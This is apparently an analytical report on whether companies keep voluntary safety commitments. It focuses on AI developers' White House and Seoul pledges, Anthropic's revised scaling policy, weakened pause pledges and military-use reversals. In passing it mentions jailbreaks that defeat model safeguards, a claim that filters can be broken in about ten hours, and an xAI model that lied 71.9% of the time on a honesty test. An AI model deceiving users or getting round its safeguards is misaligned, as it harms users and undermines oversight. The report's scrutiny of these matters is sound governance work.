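| Bangladesh Accord | Independent inspectors | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | About 90% of initial hazards repaired |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Inspectors it appointed | Lost orders for factories | 93% repaired, by its own disputed count |

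Public data alone did not make firms follow through. Anyone could look up a Responsible Care member's emissions, but King and Lenox needed years to turn those figures into a fair comparison, and their findings led to no penalties. King later found that the more effective programmes check compliance impartially and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* Responsible Care began to require independent certification in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Short and Toffel likewise found that closely inspected facilities were more likely to keep their commitments.

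Nine pledges are too few to separate the effect of enforcement from the other differences between them. The vaccine makers had strong commercial reasons to wait for their trial results. Repairing a factory is a one-off expense that a brand can share with its supplier, whereas turning away profitable borrowers costs a bank money every year. Refusing to accept penalties also did not reliably show what a firm intended. Walmart and Gap would not sign a contract that unions could enforce, yet by the Alliance's count most of the hazards in their suppliers' factories were repaired, under a programme in which a factory could still lose its orders.

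## How AI companies scored on their commitments to governments

Vaccine makers, banks and clothing brands promised such different things that comparing their records shows little about how the burden of a promise affects compliance. AI companies are easier to compare because sixteen of them signed much the same White House commitments, some of which are far more demanding than others. If compliance falls as the burden grows, the companies should have done worst on the most demanding commitments.

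### Scores on the eight White House commitments

The companies earned an average of 52% of the points on the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues scored. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%) and Apple came last with 4 (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the study's cut-off at the end of 2024. The study's text also lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%, but its detailed scores add up to 80% for Anthropic and 73% for Microsoft.

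The average depends heavily on one commitment, the marking of AI-generated audio and images. Without it, the average falls to 46%.

Wang and colleagues did not estimate how burdensome the commitments were, so the table below orders them by judgement, from least to most burdensome for a typical signatory. Marking comes first because many companies had nothing to mark. Public reports, grants and research programmes need some staff, and rewards for finding flaws need prize money. Sharing information can expose secrets to rivals, thorough testing can delay a launch, and strict security slows a company's own researchers every day. The last two columns separate members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, from the other signatories.

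| Commitment, cheapest first | All 16 | Six forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and educate the public | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
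| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 50% | 83% | 30% |
| Test models by trying to make them do harm (red-teaming) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | 44% | 0% |

Scores tend to fall as cost rises. The rank correlation between cost and score is −0.79, where −1 would mean that every step up in cost brought a lower score. But this result depends heavily on the top and bottom rows. Without them the correlation is −0.49, and six scores in random order would fairly often produce one at least that strong. The scores in those two rows also have explanations other than cost. For one, many companies had nothing to mark, and for the other, many may have had good reason to keep their security private.

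Most commitments also combine easy and demanding parts, so the individual indicators make a better test. All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum that shares information, because all had joined a consortium set up by a US government agency. Seven got the point for sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got it for sharing non-public information with the government, after they agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Similarly, seven companies documented red-teaming by their own staff and eight documented red-teaming by outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk the commitment named.

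A company's gain from keeping a commitment seems to matter as well as the cost. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have cost a large firm almost nothing. Companies can neglect even an inexpensive commitment if keeping it brings them no benefit.

The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues searched for anything the companies had done since the start of 2023, but the first companies signed in July of that year, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before it signed.

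### What a zero on security means

Wang and colleagues scored companies' protection of model weights on three indicators: cybersecurity, limits on which staff could access the weights, and a programme to detect insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero, but some of them may have had good security without disclosing it.

Suppose that half of the companies protect their weights well, and that 30% of those publish enough to earn credit. A score of zero then lowers the chance that a company has good security only from 50% to 41%. Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, are different because they work only if outsiders know about them. If 95% of the companies that run a bounty publicise it, a zero lowers the chance that a company runs one from 50% to about 5%.

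Eight companies scored zero on bounties. One of them, Salesforce, ran a bounty programme but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Even allowing for cases like this, the bounty scores are better evidence of broken promises than the security scores are. A bounty programme is probably much cheaper than good security, so this weakens the case that cost explains the low scores.

The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the security scores either. Each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so companies could disclose something. Anthropic mentioned an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described access controls, without revealing much that would help a thief. Some of the zeros may also reflect promises that didn't suit the company. A few signatories mostly did not develop their own models, and Meta released the weights of its main models, although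 it still had unreleased ones to protect.

The opposite error is also possible, because a company can earn a point with a weak programme. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safety rules. He thought such programmes arguably complied because the promise was so vague. Wang and colleagues, who scored later evidence, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on bounties and gave Google and Meta half marks.

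### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 42.5%. The first group had only two months longer to act, and both groups had at least 15 months, so the extra time explains little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the early signatories' businesses better. The electricity companies in the Climate Challenge programme showed a similar gap between early and late joiners.

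Inflection, a start-up that signed in July but was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, supports their explanation. It scored 37%, the same as several of the September signatories. The other six July signatories were all forum members and averaged 74%. One company is not enough to be sure, but being a large developer of leading models seems to predict a high score better than signing early does. These developers already had safety staff and published research before the White House asked for commitments.

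### The promise to publish a safety framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise that is much easier to check. Each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, according to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Writing a framework might take a small team a few months, and a company that already had one didn't need to do anything more.

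The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, graded the 16 companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise and gave six of those an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework a week before the summit, so the group judged the documents' contents as well as whether they existed.

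Four more companies later joined the original 16. By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An earlier version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed no framework from Nvidia and only a draft from xAI. xAI released the draft on the day of the deadline, and it applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months but took six.

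In December 2025 the number of companies with a published framework was still twelve. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published one. Of the other six, METR lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Two companies that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax, also had no framework. They and Zhipu were the only Chinese signatories, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the problem was not limited to China, since the other five companies without a framework came from elsewhere.

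Some of the six may have thought the promise no longer applied to them. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of these companies had no such model. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. But the commitment to publish made no exception for companies without such a model, and they could have published a single page saying they didn't have one.

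The 38% failure rate among the original signatories counts against the sceptical view's assumption that nearly everyone keeps promises that are easy to keep. However, the difference between the companies that kept this promise and those that didn't may reflect whether they had safety staff rather than how willing they were to make sacrifices.

The published frameworks also vary in what they commit a company to do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was about wording too vague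 for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish a framework while leaving itself free on expensive decisions, such as whether to withhold a model.

### Testing and reporting when a launch was near

Writing a safety report costs little, but a company that holds back a finished model until the report is ready can lose weeks of sales and attention. The White House and Seoul commitments both included public reporting, but neither set a deadline for publishing a report after a release.

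Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's limits and safety tests. Within a week it had opened the model to free users. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published one on 16 April, 22 days after the release and before general availability. Outside experts complained that the six-page card contained little about the tests. A fuller report came later.

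In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Google has a reasonable case based on the text of the commitments, which did not require a report on the day of release. But the report came three weeks later, too late to help anyone judge the risks before millions of people used the model. Calling a release experimental also does not reduce the risk if the public can use it.

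Three months before the release, Google had earned six of the seven points for public reporting in Wang and colleagues' study, but it did not publish its next report on time.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that the model did not need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. That explanation was defensible, since GPT-4.1 was weaker at reasoning than OpenAI's best model, though better at programming than some of its earlier ones. But it also let OpenAI decide when its own promise applied. xAI, which had accepted the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it the most intelligent model in the world. Its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

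OpenAI squeezed its internal safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in 2024, according to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. Both findings can be correct, because the indicators covered whether a company tested its models and for which risks, but not how long the tests took or whether a bad result could have stopped the launch.

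These four cases are the ones that drew criticism, so they can't show how often companies delay reports or rush tests. They also don't prove that competition was the cause, since a report may be late because the staff were busy or the company was disorganised. They do show that companies with good records were willing to release a model first and explain it later when waiting would have slowed them down.

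### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published a newer scorecard, the fourth edition of its index, in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies, some of which never signed the White House commitments, and has 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, benchmark results and answers to a questionnaire, which five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded each area from A+ to F, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute publishes the average grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

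| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− (0.88) | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | D− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
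| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F | F |

Every company scored higher on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than today's. Sharing information probably costs less, so this fits the idea that companies follow through less as costs rise. But the experts graded against absolute standards, and nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. A low grade may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a refusal to spend money on it.

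The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. Some panel members are also prominent campaigners for stricter rules. These are good reasons to distrust the exact letter grades, especially the harsh ones, but two indicators out of 37 are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

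The index also covers the Seoul promise. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Z.ai still had not published a framework, and the panel advised Mistral to publish a full one. xAI had published a framework but received an F overall. The reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

The index's four highest-ranked companies also appear in Wang and colleagues' study, where OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. Eighteen months later, the index ranked them in the same order, except that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. This is some evidence that differences between companies last, but four companies is a very small sample, and both scorecards give higher scores to companies that publish more.

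## AI companies' promises to pause or refuse work, and how they were rewritten

Publishing a safety report takes only some staff time, but stopping work on a new model could lose a company its place among the leading developers. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop such work if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew most of that promise, which had never led to a pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened similar promises. Critics see a failure to follow through, while Anthropic describes its change as an honest correction of a flawed policy.

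### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help.

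Anthropic said it would test for the next level every three months, and each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold. It designed the tests to warn somewhat before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test turned out to be too cautious. Otherwise it had to wait until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

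Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

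Anthropic encouraged outsiders to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. When it announced the policy, Anthropic was a little more guarded, writing that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety work falls behind.

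### Revisions as the first threshold came near

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic switched from testing every three months to every six, because frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones, and it dropped a fixed safety margin that it thought the science couldn't support. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

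*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the policy's second version widened the exception for rivals. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic revised its policy twice more in the spring of 2025. On 31 March it dropped its promise to define tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model, saying this added needless complexity. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. On 14 May it narrowed the threats that level 3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only insiders working for highly capable states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded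 all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process a model's weights, or who could request temporary access.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger level 3, as the critical post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be right, but a company that lowers a requirement a week before it applies has a strong motive to believe such an argument. The timing counts against the company under the test suggested at the start of this report.

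Anthropic carried out most of what it had promised for level 3. It built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tightened its security, which it had expected to occupy 5–10% of its employees. It applied the stricter rules to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous. Keeping these promises took moderate effort, which the company later called reasonable.

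The promise seems to have helped make Anthropic's models more resistant to misuse. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant without something very like the policy, because doing so required help from busy people in many departments. He has an interest in defending the company, since he works there and is married to its president. One commenter on his post thought a determined person could still defeat any company's filters with about ten hours' work, but acknowledged spending only about five hours on the question.

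### The old and new conditions for a pause

The table compares the conditions under which Anthropic promised to stop or delay its work. The last column comes from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | September 2023 (version 1.0) | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause or delay | A model is close to the next danger level and the safeguards for that level aren't ready | A model needs level 3 safeguards that Anthropic can't provide, even by temporary means | Either Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or all rivals with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's protection is weaker than theirs |
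| What it would do | Stop training until the next level's security measures are in place | Withdraw the model or delete its weights, and train nothing as capable until level 3 security is ready | Delay development and release, but in the first case only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| If rivals are careless | No change, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and lobby the US government | No promise to delay |

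A model is "highly capable" if it could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Suppose Anthropic builds such a model while a rival with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it doesn't have a clear lead and its rivals haven't all contained the risk. Under the 2023 text, whether Anthropic had to wait would not have depended on the rival's safeguards.

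The new policy also weakens some promises about models below that level. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state build biological weapons to need level 4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined. Anthropic now promises protection at least as strong as level 3, across more uses, for models that could help create new and more destructive biological weapons. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

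Anthropic did not lower the protections already in force, and it added several promises about openness. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, including some models used only internally. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a safety "roadmap", which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

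By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of these goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects. Launching research projects takes much less sacrifice than halting a model, so this is weak evidence about what the company would do if a pause became necessary. A revision later that month was more substantial, because it let the Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes commitments that depend on competitors.

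### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protection would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. He also thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

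This is the problem of pausing alone from the pause game described earlier. Anthropic's policy also calls it a collective action problem, which suggests that conditional promises might help. Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone else promised. He expects Anthropic's new commitments about competitors to do little good or harm. If he is right, those commitments are unlikely to produce a joint pause.

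The company also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people find such uncertain evidence persuasive.

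The next level of safeguards also looked out of reach. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic could protect its models against state-backed thieves within two years only by pausing, "potentially for years", or by restricting its business so severely that the effect would be similar. This is the nearest thing to a published estimate of what Anthropic would have had to give up to comply. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within those two years.

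According to Karnofsky, the prospect of having to pause was already distorting Anthropic's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but outsiders have no way to check. More generally, when a company decides for itself whether the condition for pausing has been met, a harsher consequence gives it more reason to find that it hasn't.

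The last argument is that a company should not keep a promise on paper that it doesn't intend to follow. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance outside Anthropic, saw three options for the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept the promise and later used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped the promise and explained why. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

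### The critics' case

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher quotes the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and summarises their argument that leading developers need billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. To keep that support, they argued, even a company that begins with sincere concerns about safety must behave much like any other.

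The prediction held for the promise to pause but not for the whole policy, since Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards even though they were inconvenient. Anthropic also did not discard the promise "easily". Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and describes a long and laborious process. The evidence doesn't confirm that investors caused the revision, because a company that had honestly concluded that pausing alone would be harmful could have made the same one.

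Karnofsky's forecast is close to Hermle and Leicht's. He does not believe that any leading AI company would pause alone for long because of such a policy. If a company had made the promise mainly to look good, he expects the company would abandon it once keeping it began to hurt the business. He differs from the critics mainly in thinking that it is better to admit this early.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had told critics to hold the company to the thresholds. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom, and that the company had always been free to revise the policy. But he accepts that Anthropic was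 responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

The written record supports the critics on this point. Anthropic had told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. In the first version, Anthropic said that the policy might change but that it expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It later removed the central promise, which was a different kind of change from those examples.

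### Had the promise fallen due?

Anthropic says it changed the policy before the promise required a pause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, having to stop while less careful rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". By that account, the company revised its policy without breaching the version in force. But it had also said that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds and that it was unsure whether they had passed them. A pause may therefore have been closer to being required than Anthropic's account suggests, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether it was.

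Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, with no advance public notice, although it had shown drafts to some people privately. Throughout the previous year, its published policy had contained a promise that the person leading the revision wanted to remove. Six months' notice, for example, would have given governments, customers and employees time to object or change their plans.

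Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, which required the board's approval and consultation with the Trust. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of TIME's report. Nobody outside Anthropic had the right to block it. A board member wrote that the company was no longer tying itself to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, but the board had always been free to change the policy.

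Anthropic amended its policy instead of using the exception it had written for careless rivals. Using the exception would have required it to publicly acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. Amending the policy required neither. Karnofsky considered waiting to use the exception but feared that nobody would respond, and that other companies would learn they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. An exception with demanding conditions gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite the policy instead.

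If Anthropic had revised its promises only to correct mistakes, one would expect it to have tightened some demanding ones as well as loosened others. In 2024 and 2025 it did add thresholds for AI research and advanced weapons work, but for abilities its models did not yet have. As those abilities came closer, it removed the requirement to meet the matching safeguards unilaterally. The promises it strengthened in 2026 mostly concern reporting and review, which take staff time and may cause embarrassment but don't require it to stop work.

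We would expect this pattern from a company that finds demanding promises easier to make when they are remote. It does not prove bad faith, because the problems with the thresholds may have become visible only as models approached them. Motive matters less for forecasting a pause than for deciding whom to blame. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have promised in good faith or for show, and that 80% of sincere companies and 95% of the others would rewrite the promise as it became harder to keep. Seeing the company rewrite it lowers the chance that it was sincere only from 50% to 46%. Either way, the outsider should no longer count on the company to pause when others do not.

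### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would rate the risk each model posed with safeguards in place as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. The framework made no exception for what rivals did.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework. The new version still required strong safeguards before OpenAI released a model with High capability, and OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not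 meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

These conditions are stricter than no promise, and they require a rival to have released something dangerous, but OpenAI judges for itself whether they have been met. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group.

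Google DeepMind made a similar change to its wording. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it "would" put development or release on hold or take additional precautions. In the February 2025 version, it said its response "may" include putting them on hold. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic made a similar distinction a year later.

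In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable certain catastrophic attacks if the company couldn't reduce the risk. The promise may never apply if a rival has already released a model that enables the same attack, because Meta's model would then not enable it uniquely.

The institute found in its Summer 2026 index that all four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The finding is better evidence of how the companies' wording changed than of how they will act, because whether a company stops may not match the strength of its promise.

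In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the three companies offered to stop first or specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

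### Reading a promise narrowly

A company may not need to rewrite a promise if it can argue that the promise doesn't apply. Gallagher describes three disputes over whether a promise applied, writing for the Midas Project, the campaign group that graded the Seoul frameworks.

In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. This is the clearest of the three cases because the limit was a number.

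In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

The third dispute concerns Google, which released an update to its Deep Think system the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson said the update used the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with a separate safety document,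 Gallagher inferred that the Deep Think update had used the new model.

Gallagher chose these cases to show that the system is failing, so they can't establish how often companies behave this way. But in each case, a narrow reading of the promise allowed a release to go ahead.

### Promises to refuse military work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract and in June published a set of AI principles. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

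At first, Google might have had more to lose by breaking the promise than by keeping it, because it risked driving away engineers it badly needed. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications. Since many observers expected Amazon to win, Google probably gave up much less than $10 billion.

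Google's staff had less influence by 2024. The company dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI as global competition grew, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to ensure that the likely benefits of its work substantially exceeded the risks.

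Immature science can't explain why Google revised its 2018 promise about weapons, because nobody had found that weapons were harder to identify than the company had thought. Its executives may sincerely have changed their minds about whether the work was right, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the promise was useful because it didn't depend on whether executives later found military work attractive. It lasted more than six years and ended when governments were offering AI companies much more of that work.

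Other companies loosened their rules around the same time. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic allowed selected government agencies to use its models for purposes such as analysing foreign intelligence, and in November Meta allowed American defence agencies and contractors to use its models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

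The Future of Life Institute groups Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that reversed earlier bans on military applications. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said of their former reluctance, "Boy oh boy has that changed," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The grouping leaves out some differences, since a company may allow intelligence analysis without agreeing to build weapons.

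The limits that remain can be hard to check, even for the company that set them. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Amodei about the company's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use did not violate Anthropic's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. However, Anthropic did forfeit a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

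## Costly restraint by AI companies in 2026

The Pentagon contract was one of several things AI companies gave up in 2026 in the name of safety or principle. Anthropic also kept a powerful model off the open market, and OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a planned release. The companies' promises were supposed to produce such restraint, but the companies also had other reasons to hold back, including alarming incidents, public pressure and commercial self-interest. How much of the restraint came from the promises is disputed.

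### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its remaining limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, the limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal cost it a contract worth up to $200 million. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, also barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The ban may have mattered more than the contract because it also applied to contractors that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon had threatened the ban beforehand, so Anthropic knew roughly what it might lose.

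Anthropic had never pledged to turn down military work. Its limits on that work came from its terms of use, which it had already relaxed for some government agencies in 2024. But it kept the remaining limits when a powerful customer demanded that it remove them.

Outsiders can check this case better than any of the others because the two sides litigated it. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, but the majority concluded that the company's rejection of a specific contract term had prompted the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's evidence included an occasion when Anthropic said that a possible military operation would violate its terms, which suggests that the company had applied its limits in practice.

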